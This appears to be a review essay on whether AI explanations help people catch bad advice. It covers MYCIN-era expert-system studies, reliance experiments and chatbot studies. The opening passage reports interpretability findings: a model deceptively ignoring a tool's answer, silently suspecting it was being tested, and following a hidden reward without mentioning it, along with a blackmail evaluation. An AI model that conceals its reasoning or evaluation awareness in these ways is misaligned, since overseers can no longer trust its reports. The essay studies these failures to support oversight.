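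The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had then gone back to its own figure. Deception also appeared in the translations, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. They then traced the features involved, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59. The tracing confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance and that this calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

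Translations can also reveal whether a model suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found signs of this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of the transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned it. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers translated only 50 points in each response and the relevant passage was short.

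The translations also contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring points was more likely to be true. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers therefore read the translations for recurring themes and check anything important by another method.

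Translating every point also becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about 10,000 pieces of text, because each activation takes about 500 pieces to describe. Even so, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Is the translation a trace?

MYCIN's explanations drew on a log of its steps, but the verbaliser has no such log when it translates an activation. It describes the model's state at one moment without showing how that state led to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could also make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

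If an activation contains little more than arithmetic, a tool and two numbers that don't match, a verbaliser that has learned from many stories about dishonest machines might add deception to its description. Its early training may encourage this. Before the reconstruction stage, the verbaliser learned to imitate another language model's summaries, which were educated guesses about what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage of text.

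The translation is better seen as a reconstruction, though it has a check that RIETO lacked. If the verbaliser described two very different activations the same way, the reconstructor could not recover both, and the score would fall. The check is weaker for individual sentences. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one on average, but not in every case.

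In principle, the two models could also score well by developing a private code, in which the English meant something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

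Editing a translation gives more direct evidence of whether it describes something the model uses. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit", and the translation at the end of the first line referred to rabbits. The researchers edited the translation, changing rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions back into numbers. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its other endings were garbled.

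A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the words the researchers hoped to see. They asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and adjusted the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up, but the result still suggests that the translation captured something that influenced the model's choice.

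Simpler tools are less able to make things up. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe one called the J++ lens, which reads concepts from an activation by applying a fixed linear map at each layer. It can't compose a story about deception, but it also can't explain how two concepts are related, so an overseer has to work that out.

None of this establishes whether a particular translation is accurate. Researchers could check by adapting the test suggested for RIETO, using pairs of cases in which the text looks the same but the model did different things. For example, they could take the 491 problem and suppress the features that carry the model's own early calculation, so that it had to rely on the tool, and make the tool return 491 this time so that the final answers matched. If the translations still described an answer worked out in advance, the verbaliser would be guessing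 from the situation.

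## Did explanations help users tell good advice from bad?

An entirely faithful explanation can leave readers no better at recognising bad advice, and even an unfaithful one can prompt someone to notice a mistake. Finding out how explanations affect readers therefore requires studying the readers, which researchers did from about 1980 with physicians, accountants and students.

### What physicians wanted

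MYCIN's builders began by asking physicians what they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 of them. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were on Stanford's medical faculty or practised nearby, and were the 41 per cent who returned a questionnaire that went to 149 people. (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* puts the number surveyed at 200, but the survey's own tables are based on 146.)

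The physicians rated 15 possible demands on an advisory program from −2 to +2, with positive scores for important demands. Explaining its diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, and being available at any time and place came second, with 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never making a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) came near the bottom.

It makes sense for physicians to insist on explanations but tolerate errors if the explanations help them catch mistakes. A physician who can follow the reasons for choosing a drug, and see where they go wrong, can work with an adviser that is sometimes mistaken. If explanations don't help with this, they are a poor reason to tolerate errors.

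The physicians' ratings don't quite establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. A physician could reject the demand that a program never make an error and still care more about ordinary accuracy than about explanations. The physicians didn't have to choose between a program that was right 95 times in 100 and gave no reasons, and one that was right 80 times in 100 and gave good ones. Also, 46 per cent of them had no experience with computers and were rating programs they had to imagine.

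Learning about these programs seems to have made physicians demand more of them. Half of the attendees filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial, and their average rating for all the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72. The order of importance had not changed.

Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Physicians who understand bad advice should find it easier to reject, but persuasion makes them less likely to reject any advice, good or bad. Many of the experiments that followed measured persuasion.

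### One hundred damp walls

To see why that is a problem, suppose the damp-wall program advises a builder on 100 houses and is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The builder's only choice is whether to repair the gutter before repainting, so rejecting wrong advice means making the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
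| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 68 | 94 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 12 | 2 |

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A user with well-calibrated reliance does little of either. Here, explanations reduce underreliance from 20 houses to 4 but raise overreliance from 8 houses to 18.

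Acceptance rises from 68 to 94, so a researcher who measured only acceptance would report a great success. Correct decisions also rise, from 72 to 78, but a builder who accepted all the advice without reading it would make 80.

The explanations made the builder more willing to accept advice without making him better at judging it. Without them, he accepted 75 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice, a gap of 35 points. With them, he accepted 95 per cent and 90 per cent, a gap of 5. He could have got much the same result without explanations by rolling a die for each of the 32 pieces of advice he was going to reject and accepting it unless he rolled a six. On average, he would have accepted about 96 per cent of the right advice and 90 per cent of the wrong advice.

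Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting wrong advice is *k* times as bad as rejecting right advice, the harm from the builder's mistakes is 20 + 8*k* without explanations and 4 + 18*k* with them. The two are equal when *k* is 1.6, so explanations help if *k* is lower, as it might be for gutters, and do harm if it is higher. A physician who accepts a fatal dose of digitalis has usually made a much worse mistake than one who ignores a sensible recommendation, so *k* could be far above 1.6 in medicine.

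### Justifications persuade

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) studied how explanations changed auditors' beliefs about an expert system's conclusions. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing system that gave three types of explanation: traces of its steps, justifications, and accounts of its strategy. They found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and that justifications were the most effective type at changing the auditors' attitudes.

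Clancey would probably not have been surprised, since he had complained that the tetracycline rule came without a justification. *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 research review by Gregor and Benbasat, draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a person bases a claim on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. For the tetracycline rule, the claim is that a patient should not have the drug, the data are that she is six years old, the warrant is the rule itself, and the backing is the drug's effect on children's teeth.

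Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and agreement. They thought this effect might extend from the explanation to the whole system. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, had already found a similar effect among 260 students who used a simulated expert system to match products with manufacturing processes. Traces helped the students reproduce the system's work, and justifications encouraged them to endorse it. Most of their opinions of the system depended heavily on whether it gave justifications. Justifications even improved their ratings of how easy the system was to use, although a justification doesn't make a program easier to operate. A justification may therefore also improve people's opinion of a conclusion that it doesn't support.

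A 2006 experiment tested a fully working system on insolvency professionals, rather than a simulated system on student volunteers. Of the 146 participants, 64 were partners or managers and 82 were senior or junior staff. Working on a complex case, they were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when it came with an explanation facility.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that explanations, and justifications in particular, lead people to accept more advice. They don't show how much of the accepted advice was right, because a shift in an auditor's belief towards the advice counts as evidence that the explanation worked even when the advice is mistaken.

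### The cost of one keystroke

An explanation can persuade or warn people only if they look at it. Gregor and Benbasat found that people seem not to use explanations if getting them takes "too much" effort, and even very little effort can be too much. Everett compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that students had to request, and the differences suggested that even a single keystroke may affect whether someone looks.

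In a 1995 dissertation, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, Mao tested the effect of making explanations easier to reach. Mao built two financial analysis systems that contained the same information, one with explanations provided through hypertext links and the other with ordinary text. The participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. Those with links asked for significantly more explanations of the concepts behind the advice, whether novices or experts, and their decisions also became more accurate.

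Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically, if designers could do this unobtrusively, or putting them behind links. They also wanted explanations to deal with the case at hand rather than the subject in general. This advice is sensible, but it mainly reduces the effort of getting an explanation, and checking one can take much longer. A physician can read in a few seconds that low potassium makes digitalis more dangerous, but finding out whether this patient's potassium is low may take a blood test.

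People also have to want an explanation. According to Gregor and Benbasat, they want one when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to do their part of the work. In a 1993 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal studied 80 novices and experts using a financial analysis system. They used the fewest explanations when their agreement with the system was very high or very low.

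This pattern makes mistakes hard to catch both when users agree with the program and when they are sure it is wrong. If the builder and the program both identify the gutter as the cause, the builder has little reason to type WHY, so he will probably miss an error they share. If he is already sure that the program is wrong, he won't see the reasons that might have changed his mind. Undecided users are the most likely to read an explanation and may well benefit from it, but they were already being careful.

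A system can also show an explanation to the other users, but they may ignore it. Designers would need to know whether people had read it, which they can't tell from a log of what appeared on the screen.

### More accurate by whose standard?

Some researchers did measure accuracy, and their results are more encouraging. Dhaliwal compared explanations given before the system's advice with explanations given after it. People used the explanations that came after the advice significantly more, and greater use of them improved the accuracy of people's judgements but didn't change how useful they said the system was. Greater use of the explanations that came before the advice went with higher ratings for usefulness, but not with more accurate judgements.

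A developer who had asked users which explanations they found useful would therefore have kept the ones that did not improve accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that surveys of what users want, including the survey of physicians, show which explanations improve accuracy.

Gregor's *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* studied 41 users of a personal financial planning system already in operation. Users who consulted explanations more often also performed better, and there was some evidence that this relationship was stronger for problems that required contributions from both the person and the system. This is a correlation, though, and conscientious people may read more explanations and also do better work for other reasons.

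Results like Dhaliwal's also depend on how researchers decide which answers are accurate. Nah and Benbasat (2004) describe their method in detail in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*. They used a simulated system called FINALYZER, adapted from Dhaliwal's. Participants played loan officers considering an application from an invented company, Canacom. They received five years of financial statements and rated the company from 1 to 10 on six questions, such as its ability to pay its short-term debts and the quality of its management.

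FINALYZER's analyses and explanations came from six senior financial analysts with 12 to 23 years of experience. The analysts had worked through the same case aloud while researchers recorded their reasoning. They also answered the six questions and, after two rounds of discussion and revision, agreed on scores. Nah and Benbasat used these scores as the benchmark for correct judgement.

The system's explanations and the answer key thus came from the same six people. Suppose the analysts gave Canacom a 4 for its ability to pay short-term debts. A participant who was thinking of a 7 reads the explanation and settles on a 5. Her score improves whether she found a flaw in her own reasoning or just deferred to the computer. Deferring would improve her score even if the analysts were wrong about Canacom.

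Nah and Benbasat were open about this. They called their measure "congruence", meaning similarity to the experts' judgements, and used it to assess how persuasive the system was. The same caution probably applies to Dhaliwal's accuracy figures, since FINALYZER began as his system. Participants may still have learned a good deal from six experienced analysts, which is the purpose of an expert system. But this method can't show what explanations do when the advice is bad, because answers count as right when they match the judgements of the experts behind the advice.

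Before the experiment, two accounting professors, three doctoral students and two junior analysts tried FINALYZER, and none could tell that it was not a fully working system. Its content came from real experts, so they had little chance of finding anything foolish in it. Still, seven people with relevant training could not tell from its explanations whether it could analyse a company at all.

### Novices and experts

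In Nah and Benbasat's experiment, novices were more easily persuaded than experts and found the system more useful. Groups of experts were more critical of the system and agreed less with one another. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, groups that changed their judgements after using the system did so mainly because of its explanations, not its analyses.

They used a theory of persuasion called the Elaboration Likelihood Model to explain the difference. In this theory, a message can change someone's mind by a central route, where the person thinks about what the message says, or a peripheral route, where the person responds to something else, such as how expert the source appears to be. A novice reading about Canacom might follow the argument about its debts or just assume that a financial expert system knows about finance. Either way, the novice ends up closer to the system's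 view.

Experts are more likely to think about the content because they have the knowledge to do so, but Nah and Benbasat argue that they can also be defensive. Experts who take pride in their judgement may feel threatened by a contrary view and use their knowledge to protect their existing opinion. So an expert's rejection of advice doesn't prove that the advice was poor. In the damp-wall example, a proud surveyor might catch 16 of the program's 20 errors but also reject 40 of its 80 correct recommendations. She would then make 56 correct decisions, compared with the builder's 72 without explanations.

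Explanations can also persuade experts. In the 2006 experiment, experts were more likely to follow the system's recommendation the more explanations of it they used. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes which explanations people chose in that experiment. Novices chose more definitions and more guidance on how to complete the task. Partners and managers chose more explanations of why the system suggested a course of action and what information it had used.

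Those are good questions for an overseer to ask, and the experts who asked them became more likely to follow the recommendation. They may have recognised that the reasons were sound, or professionals may find advice harder to dismiss when it is put in professional terms. We can't distinguish between these possibilities by counting how often people followed the recommendation.

The experts in these studies had learned their profession before they used the system, and people who learn with a system may not become experts in the same way. Arnold and colleagues review evidence that auditors lose skills, or never acquire them, when software does much of the work. In one study, auditors with about six years' experience had to identify the risks in a client's business without their usual software. Those from firms whose software strictly controlled their work did much worse than those from firms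 with less restrictive software. A second study compared auditors from two firms and found no difference on two simple tasks, but those from the more formalised firm did worse on two complex ones. Firms also differ in hiring and training, so the software may not account for all of the differences in performance.

Arnold and colleagues warn that users who depend on a system may not learn to recognise when it isn't working properly. Outside observers would find this hard to detect, because auditors could appear to work well with the system for years, and their growing acceptance of its advice could look like well-earned trust.

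Explanations may be part of the remedy. Arnold and colleagues ran a three-day course in which 67 novice accountants used an expert system to work through six simulated client engagements. Some saw explanations automatically, and others had to ask for them. The researchers also varied whether the screens were organised the way an expert would organise the subject. Automatic explanations and expert-like screens each brought the novices' understanding of how the subject fits together closer to experts'.

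Teaching novices how the parts of a subject are connected is a better reason to show explanations than making the advice more acceptable, because novices who understand those connections should be harder to mislead next time. But the study measured the structure of the novices' knowledge and did not test whether they would also catch more of the system's mistakes.

### When the advice was wrong

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) studied what people believe about a computer's advice before they consider its content. Their 84 participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers, even when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier if the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if-then rules.

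MYCIN's traces were written as plain rules, which helped experts find faults in them. For other readers, the same plainness may have made it seem that there were fewer faults to find. The participants could have read the arguments closely and still been influenced by the expert system label, because they credited the supposed system with an objectivity that the arguments lacked.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, tested whether users would agree with an expert system when it was wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed experienced less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system, which is the peripheral route to persuasion.

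The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Disagreeing with advice takes effort, because people have to find something wrong with it and perhaps think of an alternative. The 35 may have reported more effort, and remembered more, because they disagreed. A stronger test would be to instruct some participants to study the advice carefully and see whether they then rejected more of it.

Dijkstra's division may also make users look more careful than they were. The 35 would include someone who accepted all but one of the incorrect recommendations, as well as anyone who rejected them all. Because the comparison covers only incorrect advice, it also can't distinguish a careful reader from a participant who distrusted computers and would have rejected good advice too.

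Even so, about half of the participants caught no errors. If Dijkstra is right about how they read, a better explanation would have helped them little, because they would have left most of it unread, whether it was XPLAIN's account of potassium and automaticity, a trace of every rule, or a list of reasons against the recommendation. People who debate whether to show users a system's real reasoning assume that users will examine whatever they are shown.

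This also makes the acceptance studies harder to interpret. When a justification makes advice more acceptable, some users may have followed the argument and found it convincing, while others may only have noticed that there was one. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving some participants a seriously flawed justification. Careful readers should then accept less advice, while people who respond only to the presence of a justification should accept just as much.

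### Fields where nobody can check

To settle whether explanations help users tell good advice from bad, researchers would need to give people both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and use an answer key that didn't come from the system's own experts. They would then count how much of each kind of advice people accepted, as in the damp-wall table. The experiments described here mostly covered one part of this design at a time.

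Testing whether explanations help users tell good advice from bad takes many participants, because a good system is seldom wrong. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases, and 20 auditors each handle 20 cases. Only about 20 of their 400 decisions will involve wrong advice. If half the auditors get explanations, each group will have about ten errors to catch, and one inattentive auditor could change the result. Researchers can make the system wrong more often, but the auditors may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

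Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences, and can't readily be verified. They were probably right. Users who can't check a conclusion against the facts have to judge it by the case for it, so a good justification should have more influence.

Justifications have the most influence in fields where mistaken conclusions are hardest to expose. This would be a problem for anyone overseeing superhuman reasoning whose results they can't check.

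Acceptance is also easiest to mistake for success when the right answers are unknown. If nobody knew which of the 100 damp walls had leaking gutters, a researcher could still report that acceptance had risen from 68 to 94, but could not fill in the rest of the table. Acceptance would also be 94 if different explanations led the builder to accept all 80 pieces of right advice and 14 pieces of wrong advice. He would then catch six errors instead of two, but the researcher could not tell that these explanations were better.

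Users in these fields may not learn from experience either. The justifications will make an auditor's work feel easier, but an auditor who wrongly accepts that a company is sound may not discover the mistake unless the company fails, perhaps years later and for reasons that are hard to determine.

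## Do explanations from learned models do any better?

Few of the expert system experiments mixed good advice with bad and measured how often people accepted each. Researchers have since done this many times with models that learn from data. These researchers usually have large collections of test questions with known answers, so they can easily include some that the model gets wrong.

In early studies, people who received recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to favour explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies would have done better still by itself. In one study, people estimating house prices were wrong by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was wrong by $200,000. Anything that made people follow the AI more closely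 would have improved their estimates, even if their own judgement stayed the same.

### An adviser no better than its user

To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the AI and participants answered about equally well. Some participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Apart from an unaided group, everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the law school questions, it was a short argument adapted from a test preparation book.

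On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88 per cent, not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and law school questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Ye and Johnson's auditors had also become more willing to accept advice that came with reasons.

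The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw highlighted words did 5 per cent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. People working alone seldom made most of these mistakes, so participants may have noticed them and learned to discount the AI. If so, the explanations did no harm because people could judge the answers for themselves.

### Making people think first

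Dijkstra attributed overreliance to people hardly studying the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people study advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

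When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately found the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time. With the three other designs, this rose to 27 per cent, and the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same meals. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

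Over all the meals, the new designs made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 57 per cent with them and 56 per cent without. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the drop in overreliance came with more underreliance, because people using the new designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient in about 67 per cent of those meals rather than 72.

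People also found the designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. The benefits were uneven. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, people who enjoy effortful thinking were right 11 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2 per cent. The change for everyone else, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant.

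### The cost of checking

Another possibility is that people have a reason not to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking a conclusion (its verification cost) against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

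A small calculation makes the idea concrete. Suppose that advice is wrong with probability *q*, that a wrong answer costs the user *L*, that solving the problem alone costs *s*, and that checking the explanation costs *c*. Assume too that a check catches every error and that people always get the answer right when they solve the problem themselves. The user has three options:

- Accepting the advice costs *qL* on average.
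- Solving the problem alone costs *s*.
- Checking the explanation, and solving the problem only if the check fails, costs *c* + *qs*.

Checking is therefore better than accepting when *c* is less than *q*(*L* − *s*), and better than solving when *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*s*.

Now suppose the problem is to find the way out of a maze. The AI is wrong one time in five, and a wrong answer is as bad as losing ten minutes. A hard maze takes five minutes to solve. If the AI highlights its path on the maze, checking takes half a minute, but if it lists the path as directions ("left, up, right"), checking takes two minutes. An easy maze takes half a minute to solve and a quarter of a minute to check. The average costs in minutes are:

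| | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the hard maze, a highlighted path makes checking the advice the easiest option, whereas written directions leave the user better off accepting the advice without reading them. In the easy maze, the explanation hardly matters, because anyone can solve the maze without help.

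Vasconcelos and colleagues found much the same pattern in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. The simulated AI was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot studies. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no observable difference in mazes of 10 or 25 squares. Written directions were no better than no explanation.

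People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the table, doubling the loss from a wrong answer would raise the expected loss from accepting to 4, making even the written directions worth checking.

The last study estimated how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for doing it with an explanation as well, and the researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

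This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the experiment made the AI's mistakes unusually easy to find. Whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, its path went through a wall. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. A trained model's explanation may contain no such visible mistake, even when its answer is wrong.

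### What a highlighted path proves

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares a highlighted path through a maze to a certificate in the theory of computation, a piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly even if the solution was very hard to find. Users don't have to trust the AI, because they can check for themselves whether the path runs from the start to the exit without crossing a wall.

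Most explanations of learned models do not make the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, which praise the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to find this out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. By contrast, one highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check where Einstein was born.

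Whether an explanation can prove the answer also depends on the question. Suppose the AI only has to decide whether a maze has a way out. A legal path proves it does, but an illegal path doesn't prove it has none, since another route might work. To prove there is no way out, the AI would have to highlight something else, such as an unbroken wall separating the start from the exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one proves very little. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

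On this account, fidelity matters little for a single decision. If an AI guessed the exit and drew a path to it afterwards, the path would be just as good a proof. This supports reconstructive explanation, but only for problems where the reconstruction can be checked. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, and that they are useful for debugging.

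A poor adviser can still be useful if its explanations make its answers easy to check. In one of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let users recognise every correct answer. A user who is right 80 per cent of the time alone can accept those answers and work out the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. An adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time, but whose explanations nobody could check, might only lower the same user's accuracy.

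To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing how each experiment had turned out could have influenced them. The maze studies are stronger evidence, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took while keeping the task the same.

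### Averaging over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

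That last result is weaker than it sounds. It comes from comparing different experiments, which varied in many other ways, and it groups highlighted words with highlighted paths. If only a few of the explanations made checking much easier, their benefits would barely affect the average.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying bird pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 69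 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. Someone who knows birds can see from the picture that the AI is wrong, while someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has no good way to choose which recommendations to reject.

### Chatbots explain without being asked

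Most of those experiments used models that gave only a label or a number, so researchers had to add the explanations. Chatbots usually explain their answers even when nobody asks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested what people learn from these explanations. Its 301 participants read answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

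To score the estimates, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60 per cent. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 75 and 78 per cent. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations conveyed very little of it.

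Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence level, which was not a meaningful difference. Most participants lacked the knowledge to use the extra detail to find mistakes.

Telling people how sure the model was did help when the stated confidence was accurate. Steyvers and colleagues generated explanations that began with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched that probability, people's estimates of whether the model was right were considerably better. But people's own answers to the questions were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. Across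 the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources let people check an answer they don't already know. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine believed its explanations showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. The participants also looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

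The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult two-option questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of this table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
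|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs. (People accepted so many wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions with surprising answers, which most people in a pilot study had got wrong.)

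Even so, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources alone. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they didn't. They also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

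The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But chatbots have invented sources and cited real ones that don't support what they wrote. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could make an answer look more trustworthy, particularly to people who see the links but don't open them.

Contradictions were another useful warning. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is less than half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The difference may partly reflect the three questions themselves, since the researchers didn't plant the contradictions. People still accepted a discouragingly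 large share of answers that simple arithmetic or a second reading would have refuted.

Highlighting contradictions would make them easier to find, as the blue line did in the maze. But it would help readers catch only mistakes that leave a contradiction in the text, and nine of Theta's 12 wrong explanations were consistent.

### When checking stays expensive

Theta was wrong half the time, and the best choice of explanation depends on that error rate. Sources alone had led to the most correct decisions. If Theta had been right 95 per cent of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have decided correctly 71 per cent of the time with sources alone, 75 per cent with explanations alone and 77 per cent with both, compared with 95 per cent if they had simply accepted every answer.

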